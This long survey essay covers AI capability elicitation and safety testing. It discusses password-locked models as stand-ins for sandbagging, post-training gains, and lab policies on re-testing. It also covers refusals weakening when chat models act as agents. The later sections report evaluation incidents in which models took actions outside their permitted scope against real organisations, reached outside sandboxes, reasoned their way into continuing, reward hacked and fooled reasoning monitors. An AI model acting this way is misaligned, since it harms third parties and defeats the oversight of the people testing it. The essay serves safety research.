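To check an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose true ability they know but which doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by fine-tuning them on two kinds of example:

$$D = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

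Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{strong}}$ is an answer from a strong model and $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a much weaker one. In the programming experiment, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good code when the prompt contained the password and otherwise imitated the poor code of a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the good code without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance with it.

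On tasks that require a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize.

Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's abilities in the others. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, although those models were less securely locked to begin with. It didn't work well when the demonstrations came from an area where the researchers had never locked the model.

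Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many answers it trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Training also fell short on explaining bugs in code, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model that had supplied the hidden ability, training recovered nearly all of that ability.

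Even if nobody can write good demonstrations, a tester may be able to recognize a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated the process 50 times, which meant grading 32,000 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of poor answers, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

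These tests are fairly easy. The researchers hid the ability behind a simple condition, and they had just trained it into the model, which may make it easier to bring out than an ability learned in pretraining. In a small experiment with models of 18 million parameters, models that learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later. The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so it can't show how much tools or a large training run would add.

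Researchers have since tried to build models that are harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a second version with additional training, called circuit breaking, which makes the model's internal representations differ when the password is missing, not only its output. A simple way to recover the hidden ability is to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. This needs no demonstrations or training, but it recovers only part of the ability.

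### Prompting or fine-tuning as evidence of a limit

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines what would have to be true for a test result to serve as an upper bound. It separates what people could do with a model from whether the model itself might do better in use than in the test.

If 100 full-time contractors try to misuse a model and fail, a lone attacker with less skill and less labour available will probably fail too. This inference holds only while the model and the available techniques stay roughly the same. No team can try every technique that machine-learning researchers will publish over the next few years, so a developer that keeps its model on its own servers has to repeat the test as methods improve.

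Redwood compares two ways to estimate what a model could be made to do: prompting a helpful-only version, which is trained to comply with every request, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood worries mainly about models that underperform deliberately, but the same reasoning applies when a model underperforms for innocent reasons, such as a leftover reluctance to do harm.

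Prompting a helpful-only model is convenient because one model can serve for many tests. The result can be trusted only if the tester has thought of every likely cause of underperformance and the helpful-only training has removed nearly all of them. The training could plausibly remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up throughout the training as long as some of the requests were dangerous.

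It is less plausible for causes that affect only a few tasks. Redwood's example is a model asked to write text that will fool a detector reading the model's internal activity. No human has had to do this, and the model may write what a person would write if asked, even if it could do much better. Helpful-only training wouldn't correct this unless it included similar tasks.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task relies on different assumptions. Whatever makes the model underperform in the test must also make it underperform in the training tasks, and the training must penalize that underperformance and be effective enough to remove it.

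The password experiments give some support to the assumption about training tasks, since unlocking one area usually unlocked others. But testers often have few dangerous tasks. Redwood imagines a developer with ten, five for training and five for testing. If something holds the model back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, and training on the other five may never correct the problem.

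The assumption that training penalizes underperformance is the hardest to defend. Training on demonstrations rewards the model for acting like the demonstrator, even when it could do better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and an agent trained to copy the experts might lose that advantage. Human ratings have a similar limit, because people can't reward a strategy they don't recognize as good. An automatic check avoids both problems for tasks such as breaking into a test server, but reinforcement learning then works only if the model occasionally succeeds.

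Training may also fail to remove a weakness it does penalize. If the model underperforms on very few of the training tasks, correcting this hardly changes the average loss. Fine-tuning can even make a model worse, as imitation did in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. Testers should therefore evaluate both the original and the fine-tuned model and use the higher score, as METR recommends.

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence than testing a helpful-only model when good demonstrations or a reliable automatic check exist. When a model is far below the danger level, testing a helpful-only version is a reasonable substitute that takes less work. Neither method gives a strict upper bound on what a model could be made to do. A test with a locked model can only confirm that a method recovers abilities the researchers already know about, and Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical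 question".

### Margins for later improvement

Even perfect elicitation on the day of release would miss techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, in which a developer restricts a model if later improvements are likely to bring it to a dangerous level of capability. The size of the buffer depends on how quickly such improvements arrive.

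In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, made a rough estimate for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risks. They listed published techniques by date, estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain on an imaginary average task, and grouped the techniques into five categories, such as tools and scaffolding. Gains overlap, so they discounted all but the largest. If $C_0$ is the largest category's gain, $C_1$ the next largest and so on, the total is

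$$C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}$$

with $M = 0.6$. If $M$ were 1, the gains would simply multiply, and if it were 0, only the largest would count.

The estimated total grew about tenfold a year, or between about 4-fold and 40-fold for values of $M$ from 0.3 to 0.8. At these rates, a developer that re-tests every six months would need a margin of about 3 times the model's pretraining compute, with a range of 2 to 6 times.

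Lifland and colleagues rightly ask readers not to take the number too seriously. They chose $M$ largely by judgment, and many of the gains come from papers that show a technique on the tasks where it works best. The formula combines their latest category gains of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16 into a total of about 45,000. But they think it would be practically impossible to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming this way, which they say caps the gain there at less than 10,000. The formula has no such cap, so it probably overstates what a single model can gain over several years.

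Part of the trend also comes from using more tokens for each answer, which a user can do without any new technique. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, a model can match one with ten times its training compute by using 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. Beyond a certain point, more tokens stop helping. But a tester who can use only a small number of tokens may still need to allow a margin for users who can use more.

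A different approach avoids compute-equivalent gains and looks at the scores that developers have actually reached. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of post-trained models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models don't exceed. The estimate follows an S-shaped curve:

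$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}}$$

where $z$ is the logarithm of pretraining compute, $y_0$ is the lowest score on the curve, $L$ is the height of its rise, and $a$ and $\beta$ determine where and how steeply it rises.

For a model pretrained with $10^{24}$ operations, the curve gives 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. If a new model pretrained with the same number of operations scored 35 percent on those MATH problems, a tester would have reason to think better post-training could add about 19 points.

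To test how long such an estimate stays accurate, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated limit for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise comes from better pretraining, since the later models were not the earlier ones with new post-training.

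Published results can therefore go out of date at very different speeds. Zhang and colleagues took many of their scores from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, then tested about 2,400 more models themselves, including releases up to March 2026. The limits fitted to the leaderboard still held for most benchmarks, but in mathematics they were too low, mainly for the models with the most pretraining compute, the ones safety testers usually care about most.

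The curves are also less cautious than a safety margin should be. By design, about 2 percent of models exceed them, and one exceptionally capable version may be enough to cause harm. The data come from short benchmark questions, not long agent tasks or tests of dangerous abilities. For agents, a margin of 10 or 20 points can be far too small, since more elicitation nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated score on SWE-bench Verified.

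### Rules on elicitation and re-testing

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to a sixfold buffer and to using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. A year later, the company replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish it. Some evaluations also left out basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

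The next approach was to set conditions for re-testing models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to consider a full assessment when a model's performance had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted months because it had no good way to measure those improvements.

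The version in force since July 2026 has neither trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's public models and some used only internally. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating risks but doesn't prescribe an elicitation method. A much better scaffold for an existing model wouldn't by itself require a separate analysis, so the public might not learn of its effect until the next regular report.

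AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as regarding any one-time elicitation of a leading model's capabilities as a lower bound. The framework, which dates from April 2025, combines automated tests with less frequent but more thorough investigations. It also calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolds available, and for fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release the parameters. OpenAI still used the framework in 2026. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as having high capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

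Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it aims to test models with suitable scaffolds. The gap between an alert threshold and the critical level is a safety margin that has to cover any progress made before the next test.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on elicitation than Anthropic's current policy. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, scaffolds and extra computation where appropriate, and to match what realistic attackers could do. They also agree to run lighter tests at set points during a model's life and, generally,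 to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the same four areas of risk as the code: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Unlike a fixed list of techniques, the code's standard will become stricter as elicitation methods improve. But companies and regulators still have to agree on what counts as state of the art, and the 2024 password experiments show that elicitation results can depend heavily on a detail such as who wrote the demonstrations.

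<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: The Elicitation Game (2025) is left out. The research note records that a tool refused its full text as "not to be used", and it is unclear whether that covers the abstract as well. If it does not, a paragraph on it belongs after the one on circuit breaking. The EU Code of Practice, the Google DeepMind framework and the details of OpenAI's testing requirements were not among the pages and are given from background knowledge; check them against the current documents. -->

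## Whether safety training holds when a chat model becomes an agent

Suppose someone asks a chat model to collect the home addresses of customers who left bad reviews of the web shop and post them online. The model will very probably refuse. An agent with access to the shop's database could get the same request, and its first step would be to look up the reviews, which it might also do for a good reason.

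Developers teach models to refuse mostly in conversation, where the model's whole output is a reply to a person. Refusals learned this way tend to open with the same few words. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B began every refusal on their harmful web tasks with "I cannot" and 86 percent of its refusals on harmful coding tasks with "I can't". An agent often begins its output with a command instead, and by then it may have passed the point where it would normally refuse.

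An agent's context also differs from a chat model's. After twenty steps, tool results fill most of the context window, and the user's request is only a small part of it. A subagent may never receive the request. If its job is to match order numbers to addresses, it can't tell what the addresses will be used for.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning also rewards the model for finishing the task. An attempt that stops because the next step would be improper gets the same reward of zero as one that fails through incompetence, unless the developer has included tasks where stopping is the right choice.

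### Requests that models refuse in chat

In 2024, AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, gave agents 110 malicious multi-step tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Leading models often complied without any attempt to trick them. The same year, Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested agents that control a web browser on 100 harmful tasks, and found that models that refused in conversation often went ahead in the browser. After people reworded the requests to get past refusals, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one based on o1-preview attempted 63, so these two figures reflect both the rewording and the browser.

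Some models kept much more of their caution than others. In *SafeArena* (2025), another test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58 percent of harmful tasks when asked directly. Qwen-2-VL-72B hardly ever refused, even when the request contained openly offensive language.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the loss more directly by comparing matched requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure in the wording. The tools could, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

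Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools available, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so $\Delta$ is 52 percent. The table shows results for the version without added pressure. The last two columns show $\Delta$ with a neutral system prompt and with one that included explicit safety rules.

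| Model | Refused in chat (%) | $\Delta$, all prompts (%) | $\Delta$, neutral prompt (%) | $\Delta$, safety rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Safety rules in the prompt helped a lot with Gemma and Llama but hardly at all with Mistral. Command R looks like the safest model, more because it tended not to use tools than because it judged well when to use them. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on just 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

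The chat prompts didn't mention tools and the other versions named specific ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording. Each test also ended after one reply, which covers only the first step of an agent's work. And models in chat don't always refuse on moral grounds. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those in which the model says only that it lacks the necessary tools. The second reason no longer applies once somebody supplies the tools.

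Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They compared the models' average internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests, and treated the difference as a signal associated with refusing. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. In a random pair of one unsafe and one safe case, the unsafe case had the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

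Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases the model stopped using tools at all, and it rarely made a safer call instead. The weaker signal therefore partly explains the unsafe calls, and the signal may be more useful for monitoring an agent than for correcting it.

### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

Even light fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so training a chat model to be a better agent might weaken them by accident. The example trajectories used in this training usually show an agent completing ordinary tasks and never declining one.

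Hahm and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning chat models on harmless trajectories of either web browsing or coding. They then gave the models harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
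| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Two of the three web agents also refused slightly more often, which does not fit the consistent trade-off Hahm and colleagues describe, in which ability rises and refusals fall. Those two models had hardly refused anything before training. Their poor ability to use websites had limited the harm, and training improved that ability.

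Greater ability also explains much of the rise in Llama's harmful completions. Before the training, Llama completed about 35 percent of the harmful web tasks that it didn't refuse. At that rate, the drop in refusals alone would have raised its harmful completions from 24 to about 32 percent, but they rose to 62 percent. This calculation is rough because the tasks it used to refuse may have been easier or harder than the rest, and because the set seems, judging from the percentages, to have only 63 tasks. Gemini is a clearer case of lost refusals, although it also became more able.

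Preserving the original refusals would help a developer fix the problem in Gemini, but it would do little for the GLM and Qwen web agents, which need refusals they never had in this setting.

Hahm and colleagues propose a remedy based on the typical way refusals begin. When they made the fine-tuned Llama begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks in that trial, up from none. But its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds. The researchers score each opening by adding the agent's success rate on harmless tasks to its refusal rate on harmful ones, and use the best to prompt the language model in the next round.

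Hahm and colleagues report that PING raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3 percent on web tasks and 44.6 percent on coding tasks (apparently percentage points), while performance on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 percent. This is an easy fix for a company that runs the agent on its own servers. However, PING doesn't change the fine-tuned model's parameters, so it gives no protection when someone runs a copy of the model without the added opening.

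### Small effects on standard safety benchmarks

A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that scaffolds usually make little difference to safety scores. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 2,617 questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and when to refuse. Each model answered every question directly and in three scaffolds, and the analysis used 60,112 of the 62,808 resulting records.

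A ReAct loop and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticized the first answer each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided before collecting the data to treat anything within 2 points as equivalent. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

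Much of that drop seems to come from the question format. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split a question up, the calls that worked on the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Even without a scaffold, removing the options from otherwise identical questions raised the safety score by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy, although the two formats also used different scoring methods.

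Gringras then tried a scaffold that gave each of three workers the whole question and combined their answers. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. When the question format stayed the same, the scaffold had almost no effect on average.

The averages hide some large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a developer can't assume that a scaffold harmless with one model will be harmless with another.

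These results don't conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 questions were requests that a model should refuse. The ReAct loop gave the model a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and the model used a tool in only 3,517 of 14,441 runs. No tool could send money or publish anything. The study is good evidence that running a model in a loop doesn't by itself make its answers more biased or less truthful, but it doesn't show what the model will do when its answer is an action.

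### Harm through action in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. The models had received their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because the exercises measure attacking skill.

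The models had been asked to attack a system, and they misjudged where the assignment ended. A test of refusals would have missed this because the request itself was legitimate.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

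At first Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after altering the evidence at points in the transcript and rerunning the model from there. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's actions, although the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the preceding history were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that it pursued the task recklessly.

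Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realized its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it stopped in only about 5 percent of reruns from the same point.

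The behaviour did damage because the models had access to real systems. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, and its filters for cyberattacks would have blocked the three that it studied in depth. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. But access can't explain why Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked authorization while Mythos 5 mostly ignored signs that its surroundings were real. That difference comes from how each model tends to act in a given situation.

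A separate case shows that such behavior can occur without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers exercises in which the AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, not all of them from security tests. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around limits on what data it could reach. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

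These cases are closer to ordinary use of an agent. A person who meets a paywall or lacks a permission will often stop and ask, whereas an agent trained to complete tasks may look for another way in. Besides studying the behaviour, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, had already described how attempts to escape a sandbox are automatically blocked.

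Anthropic found, however, that monitors which read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

### Whether training improves an agent's conduct

To compare models under the same conditions, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model had ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often six of the eight production models took a severely harmful action in the exercise, and how often they tried to leave the sandbox.

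| Model | Severely harmful action (%) | Attempted escape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5 was the outlier in the exercise, and the newer models did better on both measures. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.7, so the models haven't improved steadily. The absolute rates are probably too high, because another model simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

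The latest models seem to have improved further. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the general improvement.

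A model can often reach outside its sandbox even if it rarely uses what it finds there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine work in a flawed sandbox and puts something useful outside it. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article on the test, Siren distinguishes trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this is allowed. The rate for this last behaviour was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for the newest models.

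Mythos 5.1's 12.7 percent rate is surprising because the model attempted no escapes in the earlier simulation. But the tasks were different, and a model that never breaks out in one set of scenarios may do so regularly in another. Anthropic also had no warning about Mythos 5 from pre-release tests, partly because none combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

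Clear instructions also helped. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. Adding a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each command reduced misuse to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Part of what looks like a bad disposition may therefore be a response to vague rules, although a well-trained agent shouldn't need to be told not to use somebody else's password.

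Anthropic hasn't established why the newer models behave better. It suspects that earlier training sometimes rewarded reward hacking, or earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its check instead of doing the work. Some experimental evidence supports this. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, then gave it a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The altered model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. Anthropic also found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

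Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which RLHF failed to prevent misalignment once a model moved from chat to agent tasks. Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that developers have to train an agent to behave well in the settings where it will act.

The improvement in Mythos 5.2 is hard to measure because the model often suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis of the model's internal activity during Anthropic's behavioural audit. The analysis linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

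A model's suspicion that it is being tested could push the results either way. In the simulated capture-the-flag exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, so suspicion probably made them behave worse than they would in a setting they believed was real. In the weakened sandbox, a model that suspects a test might leave alone a password it would otherwise use. The 3.1 percent could therefore be too high or too low. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by rerunning the same scenarios with stronger and weaker signs of a test, much as it did with the incident transcripts.

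<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the details of AgentHarm and of the 2024 browser-agent study by Kumar and colleagues come from background knowledge, and the 3.1, 3.3 and 39 percent figures come from the state-of-AI summary's entry for Help Net Security. Check them against the originals. -->

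## What cheap conversion means for releasing powerful models

Once a model is good at choosing commands, one engineer can write a working agent loop for it in a day or so. This supports an argument about how developers should judge a model before they release it:

1. People outside the company will be able to use the model.
2. They can turn it into an agent cheaply.
3. The developer can't foresee every way of doing this, or prevent every attempt.
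4. The developer should therefore judge the model as the agent it could become.

Like the elicitation gap, this conclusion depends on the time, skill and money available. The developer should judge the model as the strongest agent that people with access could build within those limits. That agent may turn out to be harmless, or much more useful than dangerous, so the argument is about what to test and doesn't by itself rule out a release.

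Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that when OpenAI released GPT-4, neither the company nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuse either (reproduced in Willison, 2023). Testers can at least anticipate the obvious ways to turn a model into an agent. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, describes writing a small amount of code that lets a model run programs, then testing whether the resulting agent could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This shows a developer what an ordinary agent could do, but it doesn't show what the model could do in the best agent that someone builds over the next two years.

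Prevention is difficult because, as with pass@k, rare successes become likely over many attempts. If safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts at misuse, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that stops one crude request will stop a thousand copies of it, but a method that works can spread to thousands of people in a day.

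### What a developer can still do after release

A chat product gives outsiders the least control, because the company writes the system prompt and chooses the tools, while the user only writes messages. But a user can still act as the scaffold by running each command the model suggests and pasting the result back into the chat. The four-step web-shop repair would take a few minutes. At a minute a step, a 300-step task would take five hours, which is tedious but possible. Many chat products now also include a browser or a command line, so the company has already built the agent.

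An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its replies, which is all a scaffold needs. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself. The company providing the API sees everything the model reads and writes, which often includes a record of the whole task so far, because a scaffold resends the history with every call. But someone who wants to hide the purpose of a task can divide it among subagents or accounts so that no single request looks harmful.

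The company can close a customer's account but can't get back the text the customer has saved. This text can be valuable, as the 78 GPT-5 trajectories used in *LIMI* showed. A customer could use trajectories like these to train an open-weight model, which would keep working after the company closed the account.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. The developer can't see how the model is used, and filters run only if the user chooses to run them. Users can fine-tune the model and apply any technique invented later. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, but people can rent it. Releasing only the base version makes conversion harder, since five of six recent base models solved no SWE-bench tasks in a plain scaffold, but it doesn't prevent conversion, because others can supply the missing training.

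| Access | What outsiders can change | What the developer can still do | What the developer can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The prompt, and what people do with the answers | Change the system prompt, tools and filters, suspend accounts, replace the model | Harm already done |
| API | The prompt, tools and scaffold, and sometimes the parameters through a fine-tuning service | Filter requests, suspend accounts, end fine-tuning, withdraw the model | Harm already done, and other models trained on saved outputs |
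| Open weights | Everything | Stop distributing the model, ask hosting companies to remove it, warn people at risk | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

A company can start with a chat product, add an API and publish the parameters later, but it can't reverse that last step. Starting with hosted access gives the company time to learn what people build with the model, provided it monitors use. After an open release, most remedies depend on other people. Software maintainers can fix the flaws that an agent would exploit, for example, but there is no comparably quick fix for a biological weapon.

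Open weights also help researchers foresee what a model might do after release. Many of the experiments on latent abilities and weakened refusals needed models whose parameters researchers could inspect and change.

### Systems that only answer questions

If agents are the danger, a developer might try to build a powerful system that only gives answers. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, called this a tool AI and gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. In Karnofsky's outline, a tool works out which action would best serve some aim and displays the result. An agent also takes the action, which in a scaffold can require only one more line of code, the line that runs the command.

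Gwern argues that agents will replace tools, partly for economic reasons. If a person's review takes up a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

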